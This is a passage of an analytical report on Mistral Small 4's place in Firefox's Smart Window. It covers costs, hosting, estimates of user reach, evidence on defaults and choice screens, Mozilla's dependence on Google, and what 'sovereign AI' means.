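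The computing needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. By that measure, Mistral Small 4 needs between a fifteenth and a twentieth as much as a dense model of the same size. It needs roughly a third as much, or less, as Alibaba's model on the same menu, whose name, Qwen3-235B-A22B, indicates 22 billion active parameters.

The design does not save memory, because the server has to keep all 128 experts loaded in case any of them is needed for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, that takes about 238 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. A company that serves thousands of people from the same machines can spread this fixed cost across its users.

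Mistral's list prices give a rough idea of what Mozilla might pay. Suppose the bike question produces a prompt of 10,000 tokens, mostly text from shop pages, and an answer of 300 tokens:

- Input: 10,000 × $0.15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0015
- Output: 300 × $0.60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00018
- Total: about $0.0017, or a sixth of a cent

Someone who asked 20 such questions a day would cost about a dollar a month, or about two dollars if each question took two runs of the model. Almost nine-tenths of the cost comes from the input, because Smart Window sends the model far more text than it gets back. The true figure could be quite different. Mozilla may have negotiated a discount, and neither company has said whether Smart Window uses Mistral Small 4's optional step-by-step reasoning, which produces longer and more expensive output.

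Under the Apache 2.0 licence, Mozilla or a cloud company could also run the published weights without paying Mistral. In that case, Mistral would earn only what it had agreed separately. Mistral calls the model "fully open source", but NVIDIA's page on it, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists the training data as "undisclosed".

### Who runs the model, and where

Neither Mozilla nor Mistral has said who runs Mistral Small 4 for Smart Window or in which country. Replying to a tester on its feedback forum, Mozilla confirmed only that the models are "cloud-based". Most likely, either Mistral runs the model on servers it controls or Mozilla uses a copy hosted by a large cloud company such as Google.

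The OMG! Ubuntu reviewer asked the models where they were hosted. Qwen's reply named Alibaba's cloud, the OpenAI model's reply named OpenAI's servers, and Gemini's reply didn't answer the question. The reviewer rightly doubted these answers, because a language model cannot detect what machine it runs on and produces whatever reply seems plausible from its training and instructions. Qwen's answer was probably wrong, since Mozilla's March configuration lists the model under a name ending in "-maas", a suffix Google uses for outside models hosted on its Vertex AI service.

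Other evidence suggests that at least part of Smart Window relies on Google. The setup guide for Mozilla's proxy software calls for a Vertex AI account, and Mozilla used Vertex AI in 2025 to compare Mistral Small with rival models for iPhone summaries. Adding Mistral Small 4 through the same service would have been convenient.

But there are also signs that Mistral runs the model itself. In December 2025, Mozilla included Mistral in its public list of companies that may process user data, for "providing AI-based features". Mozilla would have had little reason to do so if Google had been running the published weights and no data had reached Mistral. However, the list predates the partnership by nine months and may refer only to the iPhone summaries. Mistral also wrote in September that "partners like Mistral agree to zero data retention", which would matter most if Mistral receives the prompts.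 Neither company has said directly who hosts the model, but this evidence makes it somewhat more likely that Mistral does.

Even that would not place the computing in Europe. Mistral's *Regional inference* lets customers choose processing in the European Union or the United States for 10% above the list price, though Mistral says limited transfers to its subcontractors may still take place outside the chosen region. Mozilla has not said whether it pays for this option. The Lyon user's prompt also goes through Mozilla's proxy before it reaches any model. Mozilla's list from December 2025 names Google and Amazon as its hosting companies, so her question probably passes through an American company's cloud even if Mistral answers it from a server in France.

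## How many people the channel can reach

Firefox has about 200 million monthly users. Mistral can reach only those who live in a launch country, use a desktop computer, turn on Smart Window and pick Mistral's model. Neither company has published figures for the last two conditions. A rough estimate is that Mistral has between 15,000 and 2 million regular users in Firefox. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Mozilla knows how many people turn on Smart Window.

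### Firefox's user numbers

In the latest figure, two Mozilla engineers told an internet-standards meeting in July that Firefox collects technical data from about 200 million monthly active users (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026, *A Browser's Perspective*). They took the number from Mozilla's public data report. Mozilla's *This Week in Data* (2026) graphs the same data for phones and desktops combined, and the line is nearly flat from 2021 onwards.

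The figure counts some people more than once, because Mozilla counts "clients", roughly one for each copy of Firefox in use. Someone with Firefox on a work computer, a home computer and a phone counts three times. But the figure leaves out people who have turned off data reporting.

A monthly count includes people who opened Firefox only once that month. Daily users would be a better basis for judging an assistant meant for use while browsing. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in June that Mozilla's data showed daily users rising and monthly users largely stable, but it did not give the daily number.

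### Browser share by country and device

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, publishes each browser's share of the requests it handles. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) compiled the figures below, which exclude traffic that Cloudflare attributes to bots. The world figures cover July to September 2026, and the country figures cover four weeks from mid-June to mid-July.

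| | All devices | Desktop | Mobile | Change in desktop share over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.65% | 7.40% | 0.66% | −0.65 points |
| Germany | 11.82% | 20.86% | 2.49% | −1.67 points |
| France | 8.01% | 14.94% | 1.56% | −0.85 points |
| Canada | 5.52% | not given | not given | not given |
| United States | 4.51% | 7.38% | 0.92% | −0.64 points |
| United Kingdom | 3.27% | 6.48% | 0.59% | −1.14 points |

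Smart Window runs only on desktop computers, so the desktop column is the relevant one. France looks like a good first European market, since Firefox accounts for about one in seven desktop requests there. Germany would be even better, at one in five. The United Kingdom is the weakest of the five countries.

Over the year, Firefox lost desktop share in all four countries with desktop figures, most of all in Germany, where its share is highest. Its total share held up better because desktop computers produced a growing part of web traffic. Firefox's main audience, desktop users, is therefore shrinking relative to its competitors', although Mozilla's own user count does not show a matching fall.

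### Why shares and user counts differ

A browser's share of web traffic can fall while its number of users stays the same, either because those users load fewer pages or because people with other browsers load more.

Statcounter measures browser share by counting page views, using code on more than a million websites. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* shows how this differs from counting visitors. If one person loads one page in browser A and 500 pages in browser B, each browser has a 50% share by visitors, but browser A has less than 1% by page views.

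User counts are a better starting point than page views for estimating how many people might try Smart Window. But they count someone who opens Firefox once a month the same as someone who spends all day in it, so page views are better for measuring how much people use a browser.

Estimates of Firefox's share also depend on the tracker. Statcounter put Firefox at 2.8% of page views worldwide in September 2026, and at 6.11% on desktop. Cloudflare's figures for that month were 3.64% and 7.26%. In the spring, when people claimed that Firefox was losing millions of users a month, a Mozilla engineer said on Reddit that Statcounter misses some Firefox users because ad blockers treat its code as a tracker and block it. PiunikaWeb objected that people use ad blockers in other browsers too.

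Both points have some merit. If Firefox users block trackers more often than other people do, Statcounter will understate Firefox's share. But blocking can explain a falling share only if it became more common among Firefox users during the year. Cloudflare counts requests on its own network, so ad blockers do not stop it from counting, and it also recorded a decline, from 3.85% to 3.65% in a year. That is much smaller than the fall PiunikaWeb read from Statcounter's graph, from 5.88% in June 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026. PiunikaWeb did not say which devices the graph covered, and its last figure is hard to reconcile with either of Statcounter's September figures. Most likely, Firefox's share is declining slowly while its number of users stays roughly steady.

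### Countries, devices and accounts

Smart Window was available in the United States, Canada and France when the partnership began. In late September, Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) and Cubbins's *Firefox expands Smart Window beta rollout and explains how to actually use* (2026) reported that Mozilla was opening it to more users, but still described it as a beta. In August, Thurrott's *Mozilla Evolves Smart Window in Firefox Ahead of General Release* had described a batch of new features as preparation for the full launch.

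There is no clear sign that Smart Window has reached the United Kingdom or Germany, where Mozilla planned to launch it before the end of 2026. The forum thread where bkidane gave that schedule was still active after Firefox 159 came out in October, but nobody from Mozilla had reported either launch in the thread. A launch in November or early December remains possible.

Even people in a launch country may not have access to Smart Window. One participant in the thread updated to Firefox 159, read Mozilla's article about the feature, and spent a long time searching the settings before learning that Mozilla was releasing it in stages and that it wasn't available on that computer. The user did not name a country, though, and may have been outside the three markets.

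The channel doesn't reach phones, and this seems unlikely to change soon. Mozilla's *See what's next for Firefox*, a roadmap updated on 7 October, lists three Smart Window features, all for desktop: picking up earlier browsing, watching pages for changes and filling in forms. This limits Mistral's reach less than it would in most browsers, because about nine-tenths of Firefox's traffic comes from desktop computers.

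Old hardware is a smaller obstacle, because Smart Window's main models run on remote servers. According to Mansfeld and Inden, a quarter of desktop Firefox users have a processor with two cores, and about 11% have 4 gigabytes of memory. Such machines could not run a large language model themselves. But about 6% of desktop users cannot use Smart Window at all, because they have a version of Windows older than Windows 10 and can only run a version of Firefox that predates the feature.

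Users then need a Mozilla account. Mozilla did not say in the partnership announcement how many Firefox users have one. Many people use Firefox for years without an account, because they need one mainly for extras such as syncing bookmarks between devices.

In *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little*, the It's FOSS reviewer also had to activate the feature on a web page and accept additional terms and a separate privacy notice before reaching the set-up choices. Mozilla may have shortened the process since that early beta, but some people will still give up before finishing it.

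### What Firefox users think of AI features

Firefox 148 added a setting, "Block AI enhancements", that turns off the browser's AI features. A Mozilla representative told Techlore, a digital privacy site, that the setting also deletes AI models stored on the computer and stops messages promoting AI, and that users can turn individual features back on. People who use the setting should therefore never see an invitation to try Smart Window. Mozilla also committed to "the option to say no to AI altogether" in its latest annual report.

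There is no public figure for how many people use the switch, so the evidence about attitudes comes from reviews and forum posts.

The harshest review is from OMG! Ubuntu, which tested an unfinished version in Firefox 149. The reviewer objected to Memories drawn from old browsing and found that the assistant mostly rephrased Google's results page and added confident guesses. Its sidebar kept reopening after the reviewer closed it. The reviewer did not want AI as the main way to browse and doubted that such features would reverse Firefox's loss of market share.

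It's FOSS tested a later version of Smart Window and reviewed it more favourably. The reviewer got good summaries and relevant follow-up questions, saw no major errors, and called the AI "useful without being pushy", but still preferred to keep AI out of Firefox on most days. If that preference is common, people may like Smart Window without using it regularly.

The replies to bkidane's post were mixed. One user wanted Mozilla to show more scepticism about AI and mentioned the land and water that data centres use. Another accused Mozilla of moving the command for closing duplicate tabs into Smart Window, then found that it had only moved within the same menu. Mozilla replied that the change had nothing to do with AI. This minor mistake suggests that some users now suspect an AI motive behind ordinary browser changes.

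Others liked the product. One looked forward to its launch in more countries, and another used it regularly for research and valued having Memories stored on the computer. A third was glad to have Mistral Small 4 as an option, and this was the only comment in the thread about the model. That user complained about the purple and orange colour scheme and the shadow that Smart Window casts over web pages.

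These reviews and forum comments are not a reliable sample of Firefox users. Both reviews come from sites for Linux users, and only about 6% of desktop Firefox users run Linux. Forum participants also tend to have stronger opinions than people who never think about their browser.

TechnologyChecker argues that nearly everyone who uses Firefox chose it, whereas most large browsers come preinstalled on phones or computers. It overstates this by saying that no operating system includes Firefox. Ubuntu and several other versions of Linux do, but they account for few users. TechnologyChecker also attributes Firefox's popularity in countries such as Germany to concern about privacy. It shows that Linux use does not explain the pattern, but it doesn't test privacy attitudes directly.

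If the theory is right, it could help or hurt Mistral. People who install a different browser to avoid Google may be more willing than most to try a European model, but also more reluctant to let any AI system read their tabs and history.

Mozilla's standard answer to objections is that Smart Window is opt-in. bkidane wrote that it "doesn't do anything unless you turn it on yourself" and that the ordinary and private windows had not changed. This should reassure people who fear having AI forced on them, but it doesn't answer those who think Mozilla should spend its money on something else. Being opt-in also limits how many people Mistral can reach through Firefox, because far fewer people will use a feature they have to turn on than one that is on by default.

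### An estimate of Mistral's reach

The number of people who regularly use Mistral in Smart Window is the product of five factors:

users = U × c × a × m × r

- U is the number of monthly Firefox users.
- c is the share of them who are in a launch country and use Firefox on a desktop computer.
- a is the share of those eligible people who sign in to a Mozilla account and turn on Smart Window.
- m is the share of Smart Window users who choose Mistral or accept it when Mozilla recommends it.
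- r is the share of those who still use it in a typical month.

Only U rests on a published count. Some data exists for c, though it is crude. In July 2022, Statcounter recorded 5.3 billion page views worldwide, of which 1 billion came from the United States and 112 million from Canada. France was not among the ten largest countries in the sample, so it had less than the 109 million of Poland, in tenth place. Each country's part of Firefox's total use is roughly its part of all page views, multiplied by Firefox's share in that country and divided by Firefox's share worldwide (3.68% in the same four weeks as the country shares):

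- United States: (1,000 ÷ 5,300) × (4.51 ÷ 3.68) = 23%
- Canada: (112 ÷ 5,300) × (5.52 ÷ 3.68) = 3%
- France: at most (109 ÷ 5,300) × (8.01 ÷ 3.68) = 4.5%

Together the three countries account for up to about 31% of Firefox use by this method. The sample is four years old, depends on which websites use Statcounter (Turkey ranks third), and counts page views rather than people. The estimate therefore assumes that 20% to 30% of Firefox users live in the three countries and that 75% to 90% of those use it on a desktop. The 75% figure allows for desktop users probably loading more pages each than phone users, which would make desktop's share of traffic larger than its share of users. Multiplying the two ranges gives 15% to 27% for c.

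The values for a, m and r are assumptions made without direct data. For a, 1% would mean that most people ignore the feature, and 10% would be a very good result for a beta that requires an account. For m, an even split between three models would give 33%. The low case is a little below that, and the high case applies if Mozilla's recommendation works well. For r, the low case applies if most people try the assistant and then forget about it.

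| Factor | Basis | Low case | High case | Users if only this factor takes its high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Mozilla's count | 200 million | 200 million | no change |
| c | Assumption, partly from traffic data | 15% | 27% | 27,000 |
| a | Assumption | 1% | 10% | 150,000 |
| m | Assumption | 25% | 60% | 36,000 |
| r | Assumption | 20% | 60% | 45,000 |

In the low case, 30 million people could use Smart Window, 300,000 turn it on, 75,000 of them use Mistral, and 15,000 are still using it in a typical month. In the high case, 54 million could use it, 5.4 million turn it on, 3.2 million use Mistral, and about 1.9 million keep using it.

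The high result is about 130 times the low one, and the activation rate, a, accounts for more of that gap than any other factor. Raising it from 1% to 10% multiplies the result by ten, while no other factor changes it more than threefold. The number of Smart Window users would therefore narrow the range more than anything else Mozilla could disclose.

The planned launches in Germany and the United Kingdom would help less. By the same calculation, Germany accounts for about 7% of Firefox use and the United Kingdom for about 4%. Adding both would increase the estimate by roughly a third, to 20,000 people in the low case and 2.6 million in the high case. New countries would add more if people there were more likely to turn on Smart Window, which is possible in Germany but untested.

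Under the present arrangement, Firefox would give Mistral about 1.9 million monthly users even in the high case. That is slightly less than twice the million downloads that Le Chat's mobile apps had in their first two weeks in 2025. Many of those who downloaded Le Chat may have stopped using it, so Firefox could still become a valuable addition for Mistral. In the low case, it would add very few users compared with the apps. Firefox would offer Mistral mass distribution if Mozilla switched on Smart Window for every eligible user and gave them all Mistral's model. The potential audience would then be 30 to 54 million people in the three countries, but Mozilla has not promised to take either step.

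## What a recommended place in a browser is worth

Neither Mozilla nor Mistral has published how many Smart Window users accept the recommendation to use Mistral's model. The closest evidence comes from web search. Search companies have paid browser makers for prominent positions for about two decades, and economists have measured how much those positions affect which search engine people use.

### Exclusive, default, recommended and listed

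A company that supplies part of someone else's product can hold one of four positions, and Firefox has examples of all four. An exclusive supplier handles every request. A default supplier handles requests from everyone who makes no choice. When users are choosing, the product maker endorses a recommended supplier and includes a listed supplier without endorsing it.

| Position | What a user does to get this supplier | Example in Firefox |
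|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Uses the feature | Mistral Small, for page summaries on iPhones without Apple's AI |
| Default | Nothing | Google, for web search |
| Recommended | Accepts a suggestion | Mistral Small 4, in Smart Window |
| Listed | Picks it unprompted | Le Chat, in the chatbot sidebar |

Mistral is more prominent in Smart Window than in iPhone summaries, but its place there guarantees less use. According to a change in Mozilla's public task tracker, the browser's model setting is empty until the user makes a choice during setup, so new users don't get Mistral by default. However, Mozilla may have moved some existing users to Mistral without asking, if they picked the Personalized option when it ran on OpenAI's model.

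The recommendation's value depends a lot on its form, which neither company described in its announcement. If Mistral is already selected on the setup screen and the user only has to press "continue", the recommendation works almost like a default. A badge beside one of three unselected options would have less effect. In May, Mozilla recommended Alibaba's Qwen to undecided users in an answer near the bottom of a help page, which few people will have read before choosing. Mozilla's promise of "no defaults you didn't choose" makes a preselected option less likely but doesn't rule it out.

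Mistral may be just a listed option in France, its home market, since Belfiore reported the recommendation only for the United States and Canada.

### Firefox's switch to Yahoo

In late 2014, Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine for Firefox users in the United States, and in 2017 it switched back. Mitchell Baker, then Mozilla's chief executive, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that the Yahoo arrangement had failed because Firefox users wanted Google. In 2024, a federal court ruled in that case that Google was a monopolist and had acted anticompetitively.

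Baker's testimony supports Google's argument that a default cannot hold people who clearly prefer something else. But it doesn't show that the position was worthless to Yahoo, which received searches from everyone who didn't bother to switch back. The episode is also hard to interpret because Mozilla changed the default for all its American users at once, leaving no comparable group of Firefox users who still had Google as the default.

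Mozilla's accounts don't settle the matter either. Its royalties, most of which come from search companies, rose from about $306 million in 2013 to $323 million in 2014, according to its audited statements. Yahoo was the default for only the last weeks of 2014, so the increase is almost no evidence of how well the new arrangement worked.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) avoided the comparison problem by running a randomised experiment, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension, which recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. Before the experiment, 96% of the participants did most of their searching on Google.

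The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or one of three treatments. In the control group, the search engines' shares did not change. The table gives the results for people who started on Google.

| Treatment | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active Choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
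| Switch Bonus | Offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for 14 days, then asked people to choose | At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then gave no further instructions | 81% switched; Bing's share among them was 66% after a week and 46% after two months |

Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect. Paying them to try Bing and then asking them to choose kept about 19% of the group on Bing (58% × 33%). Changing the default to Bing and then leaving people alone kept about 37% on Bing after two months (81% × 46%), even though the payment covered only two days.

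Of the people still using Bing after a change of default, 38% said in the exit survey that they preferred it, and 42% said that they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Many Google users had never given Bing a fair trial, and trying it also changed opinions in the Switch Bonus group, where 66% of the people who decided to keep it said it was better than they had expected.

Preferences were often weak. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, so some people did care which search engine they used. The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's search results for some participants. These participants noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

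Allcott and colleagues used the results to model the American desktop search market and simulate several policies. A choice screen on Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but many people would be using a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and showing the choice screen later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

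The experiment covered only desktop computers, which suits a comparison with Smart Window. Its participants were richer and better educated than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond more than others to a $10 offer. These problems affect the exact percentages more than they affect the very large gap between the effects of asking people to choose and of changing what they use.

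### Choice screens in Europe

The European Union has tried choice screens in real markets. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required large technology companies such as Apple and Google to show phone users a list of browsers or search engines instead of setting their own as the default. An earlier EU antitrust case against Google had led to a choice screen for search engines on Android phones. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo that found small effects from that earlier screen, similar to the 1.2% that Allcott and colleagues found in their own experiment.

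Mozilla has reported a better result for browsers, saying that the number of people using Firefox on iPhones in Germany and France grew strongly after Apple introduced its browser choice screen. The growth started from a low base. Even in the summer of 2026, Firefox accounted for less than 3% of mobile web requests in either country, by Cloudflare's count, so a choice screen could double its mobile audience without changing the market much.

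Unlike Mistral, Firefox also had a name that many people already knew, perhaps from using it on a computer, and the choice screen reminded them that they could have it on their phone. A choice screen does much less for a name people have never heard, unless something else on the screen gives them a reason to pick it. In Smart Window, that reason is Mozilla's recommendation or the label "Personalized".

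### How AI models differ from search engines

Smart Window's setup screen resembles the Active Choice treatment, but the experiment's result doesn't imply that only about 1% of users will pick Mistral. Nearly everyone in the experiment already had a favourite search engine and was happy to keep it. New Smart Window users have no existing model to keep, so none of the three suppliers has an incumbent's advantage, though Google is far better known than Alibaba or Mistral. ChatGPT, the AI product many people would look for first, isn't on the menu. A recommendation could therefore have a large effect, though the search experiment did not test one.

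A more serious difference is that Smart Window users may not notice which model is answering them. People who use Bing see its name above every page of results. If the results are better than they expected, they know the results came from Bing and can use it again on another computer. The learning that Allcott and colleagues measured depends on people knowing which search engine they used. Someone who gets a good answer from Mistral Small 4 may conclude only that Smart Window works well.

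Mozilla has made suppliers' names easier to find since the early beta. For Firefox 151, Mozilla's task *Update Settings > Assistant model strings* changed the settings page to name each model's maker, for example "Model gpt-oss-120B by OpenAI". A related change added the maker to the setup screen. Mozilla presumably names Mistral in the same way, so a person who reads the screen carefully will see its name.

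Not everyone notices the maker's name. The It's FOSS reviewer who chose OpenAI's model by accident was using Firefox 151.0.2, so the name was probably on the screen. The reviewer tests software for a living and disliked the choice enough to go into the settings, but still missed the name at first. An ordinary user with no opinion about AI companies is even less likely to notice it.

After setup, Mistral's name mostly disappears, and people come to know the assistant as Smart Window. The satisfied users on Mozilla's product page credit "the assistant" or "this smart browser". Mistral has a weaker position in the chatbot sidebar but is much more visible there, because people who choose Le Chat open Mistral's own website.

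### What Mistral gets from the deal

A company usually wants distribution to bring some combination of payment, user accounts, data for improving its product, brand recognition and habitual use. Google gets most of these as Firefox's default search engine. A search in the address bar takes the user to Google's page, where Google can show advertisements, apply its privacy terms and invite the user to sign in.

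Mistral gets no user accounts, because people sign in with Mozilla and their questions reach the model through Mozilla's proxy. Mistral can't e-mail these people or sell them a subscription, and it can count them only through totals Mozilla chooses to share. If they later sign up for Le Chat, Mistral can't directly tell that Firefox brought them.

Mistral also gets no conversations to learn from, because model providers agree to zero data retention. Mozilla asks users to report bad answers on its own forum, and it receives any chat logs they agree to share for human review. Mozilla may tell Mistral in general terms where its model does badly, but neither company has announced such an arrangement.

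Mistral is selling privacy as part of this offer, so it could hardly demand the data. Going without the data may also matter less than it seems. Allcott and colleagues estimated from Bing's search logs that access to all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing results that people click from 23.5% to only 24.8%. They call this estimate speculative, and a search engine learns from clicks differently from a language model, but it is a reason not to assume that more user data always brings a large advantage.

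Mistral may gain a little brand recognition, but the product rarely shows its name. The announcement probably did more, because it put the two names together in headlines in at least three languages that reached people who will never open Smart Window.

Users will form a habit around Smart Window. Since Firefox 151.0.2, they have been able to make it the window that opens whenever they start the browser, which helps build a daily routine. But that routine is opening Firefox and typing a question, so it would continue if the model changed, and most users would not need to do anything.

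That leaves payment, the gain about which the companies have disclosed least.

### Who pays whom

In web search, the supplier pays the browser. Google pays because it earns advertising revenue from searches. It spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices, according to the court ruling that Allcott and colleagues cite. An AI model's answer in Smart Window costs money to produce and earns its supplier no advertising revenue, so Mozilla would naturally pay the supplier.

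In August 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox* reported that Mozilla was paying Exa, which provides web search for Smart Window, and that Smart Window would not immediately help Mozilla find new sources of revenue. Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, said in the article that it was "too early for us to make a call" about how to earn money from AI. This would have been an odd thing to say if Mistral were going to pay a large sum for its place five weeks later.

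The daily limit on chats also suggests that Mozilla pays for inference, because it would have less need for a limit if its suppliers ran the models for free. Mozilla most likely pays Mistral, or a cloud company hosting the model, to use Mistral Small 4, perhaps at a discount in return for publicity. Neither Mozilla nor Mistral has confirmed this.

The sums are probably small. At Mistral's list prices, a typical question might cost about a sixth of a cent, so someone who asked five a day would cost Mozilla about $3 a year. At that rate, the estimated 15,000 to 1.9 million regular users would cost between $46,000 and $5.8 million a year, or twice that if each question takes two runs of the model. Mistral would receive the full amount only if it hosts the model itself and Mozilla pays the list price.

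Mozilla could afford even the higher figure for now, since *State of Mozilla 2025* reports reserves of about $1.4 billion. But a free assistant costs more as it becomes more popular, which makes it awkward to promote, and Mozilla will eventually need a way to pay for it. It could sell a subscription with a higher daily limit, show advertisements, or charge AI companies for a good position on the menu.

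Charging for position would be the most important of these for Mistral. Mozilla already charges for placement in search, so it knows how to negotiate such deals. Mistral would then have to pay for a recommendation it may now get for free, and it could have to bid against Google.

### Mozilla's dependence on Google

Google supplied most of Mozilla's income both before and after the Yahoo years. According to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*, Google provided 85% of the Corporation's $66.8 million revenue in 2006 and 86% of its revenue in 2024, in exchange for being Firefox's default search engine. Internet News' *Mozilla 2013 Revenue Reported at $314 Million* (2014) reported that Google paid 90% of Mozilla's royalties in 2013, about $275 million, or 88% of total revenue. Mozilla has other income, such as advertisements on the New Tab page and subscriptions to its VPN, a service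 that hides a user's internet address, but these sources have not ended its reliance on Google.

This dependence gives Mozilla a financial reason to be careful with Smart Window. When a user asks the assistant a question instead of searching on Google, Mozilla pays for the answer and may lose the income from the search. Varma replies that AI has not reduced searching so far and that searches per person have gone up. But he was referring to statistics for the whole search industry, and people who choose to open an AI window may behave differently.

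A court could also end Google's payments to Mozilla. In August 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026) reported Mozilla's warning that it might have to leave the browser market if it could no longer accept them. Mozilla has an interest in making the danger sound serious, and its reserves would give it some time to adapt. Still, losing more than four-fifths of its revenue would force it to reduce its spending sharply, and a free AI assistant would be easy to cut.

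Mistral's place in Firefox therefore depends indirectly on Google, which pays for most of the browser and also supplies a competing model on the same menu. There is no public sign that Google has tried to influence the menu, and Mozilla's recommendation of Mistral suggests that Mozilla is free to promote a Google competitor. But Mozilla would have far more to lose in a serious dispute with Google than in one with Mistral.

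### The case that a modest place still matters

The deal can be worthwhile for Mistral without millions of Firefox users, because Mistral sells mainly to companies and governments, which want evidence that a model works in a real product. Mozilla tested Mistral Small 4 for its own purposes, offered it to the public and announced that it was happy to recommend the model. Mistral can mention this to a bank or a ministry whether Smart Window has 15,000 Mistral users or 1.5 million.

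Some evidence suggests that people in the industry pay attention to such choices. When Mozilla explained why it had picked Mistral Small for iPhone summaries, AI Productivity's *Mozilla Reveals Why It Picked Mistral-Small to Power Firefox's Shake to Summarize* recommended the explanation to readers interested in how companies choose models for real products. One article probably didn't bring Mistral many sales, but it went to the sort of reader who might buy from the company.

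The search experiment also offers some support, since many Google users had underestimated Bing and changed their minds after using it for two weeks. If people who have barely heard of Mistral assume that a French model must be worse than an American one, a good experience in Firefox could correct that. Even a small group of satisfied users might recommend the model to others, if they know they are using it.

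Mistral may also learn how well its model performs, without seeing any conversations. In Smart Window, the model has to produce short, accurate answers from long, messy web pages in two languages. Mozilla's engineers can compare its results with those of Google's and Alibaba's models on the same tasks. Mistral would find that comparison hard to reproduce on its own and valuable if Mozilla shared it.

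These benefits probably cost Mistral little. It had already built the model and released it for anyone to use, so the extra expense was mostly staff time and perhaps a discount.

### The case that Mistral is a replaceable supplier

A place on the menu offers little security. Mozilla gave OpenAI's place to Mistral within months, although OpenAI is much better known, and Mozilla has kept the right to replace Mistral too.

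Replacing a model is also easy. When Mozilla upgraded Google's model in the spring, the employee who requested the change to the help page wrote that the upgrade might go out before the next scheduled version of Firefox. Mozilla told its testers to confirm the upgrade by looking for the new model name in the settings, where most users would have had no reason to look.

User inattention makes this worse for Mistral. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of search users are persistently inattentive and keep whatever search engine they have, even if they would strongly prefer another. Such people would stay with Mistral in Smart Window only until Mozilla put another model behind the same label, and then they would stay with the replacement. Inattention protects the default provider in ordinary search, but in Smart Window it protects Mozilla, because Mozilla chooses the model behind each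 label.

Slightly better quality might not keep Mistral in Firefox either. Participants in the experiment barely reacted when the researchers made Bing's results worse, and Mozilla itself had accepted slightly poorer summaries on the iPhone for a lower price. If another company offers a cheap open model with good French, Mozilla could switch with little risk of complaints. Mozilla could even keep using Mistral's model without working with the company, since anyone may run the published weights.

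Dropping a European partner after a few months would embarrass Mozilla, especially during a launch in Germany, because it has publicly presented the partnership with Mistral as a stand against the dominance of a few large companies. This gives Mistral some protection that OpenAI never had, since Mozilla had not built a public campaign around OpenAI's model. But the embarrassment would fade with time, and it would not stop Mozilla from recommending a different model while leaving Mistral on the list.

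The available evidence suggests that Mistral is a replaceable supplier of answers to Firefox users, and that the main benefit it can keep is Mozilla's endorsement. The endorsement will probably help Mistral sell to businesses more than it helps win consumers, because Mistral's sales staff will tell business buyers about it, while many Smart Window users will never notice whose model they are using.

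## What sovereign AI means and how far the Firefox deal fits it

A French person who picks Mistral in Smart Window gets a French model inside an American service, so the deal fits some meanings of "sovereign AI" much better than others. It brings a European company some business and gives French users a model that Mozilla chose partly for its languages. It does little to protect those users from a service cut-off or a legal demand from abroad, the two dangers that European governments stress most.

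### Four meanings of the term

People use "sovereign AI" for at least four different goals:

- Continuity: no foreign company or government can cut off the service.
- Jurisdiction: the user's own country makes the law that governs the data and the companies handling it.
- Industry: the skills, jobs and income from building AI stay at home.
- Language: models work well in local languages and fit local culture.

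Luxembourg bought Mistral's technology mainly for reasons of jurisdiction. The Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) describes running all the systems on site so that sensitive data remains "under the exclusive control of the State".

Mensch made the industry argument in October 2026, during a debate about whether Europe should stop trying to build frontier models, the most capable kind. He warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers", and the head of DeepL, a German translation company, said "We need our own models" (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026). Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument. That month it presented a new model, ML4, as the strongest open-weight AI outside China, and Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) described the company as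 betting that European sovereignty would win it customers.

A system can meet one of these goals and miss another. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), the company decided in August to run other developers' open models on its platform, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A French bank that used GLM on Mistral's European servers would do well on continuity and jurisdiction, even though Chinese engineers built the model. Mistral evidently does not think a model has to be European to be part of a sovereign system.

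### From states and companies to "everyone"

Before the Firefox deal, Mistral mostly used the word "sovereign" for organisations. In July, Mensch described the company's mission as putting frontier AI "in the hands of every organization", and in August, Mistral wrote that "every enterprise and country" must control the models it uses. In September, the mission became putting frontier AI in "everyone's" hands.

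This is a large change, because an organisation has powers that an individual lacks. A bank or ministry can choose where a model runs, adapt its weights, inspect the system and negotiate a contract. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced its latest funding round, defined sovereign AI as control over data, models, computing and the finished system. A person using a ready-made model in Smart Window has very little of any of these:

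- Mistral wants data to stay inside the organisation's boundaries. A Smart Window prompt leaves the user's computer and goes to Mozilla and then to whoever runs the model.
- Mistral wants customers to be able to control and customise the model. In Smart Window, Mozilla writes the model's instructions, and in May Mozilla told users that they could not customise the ready-made models beyond creating Memories.
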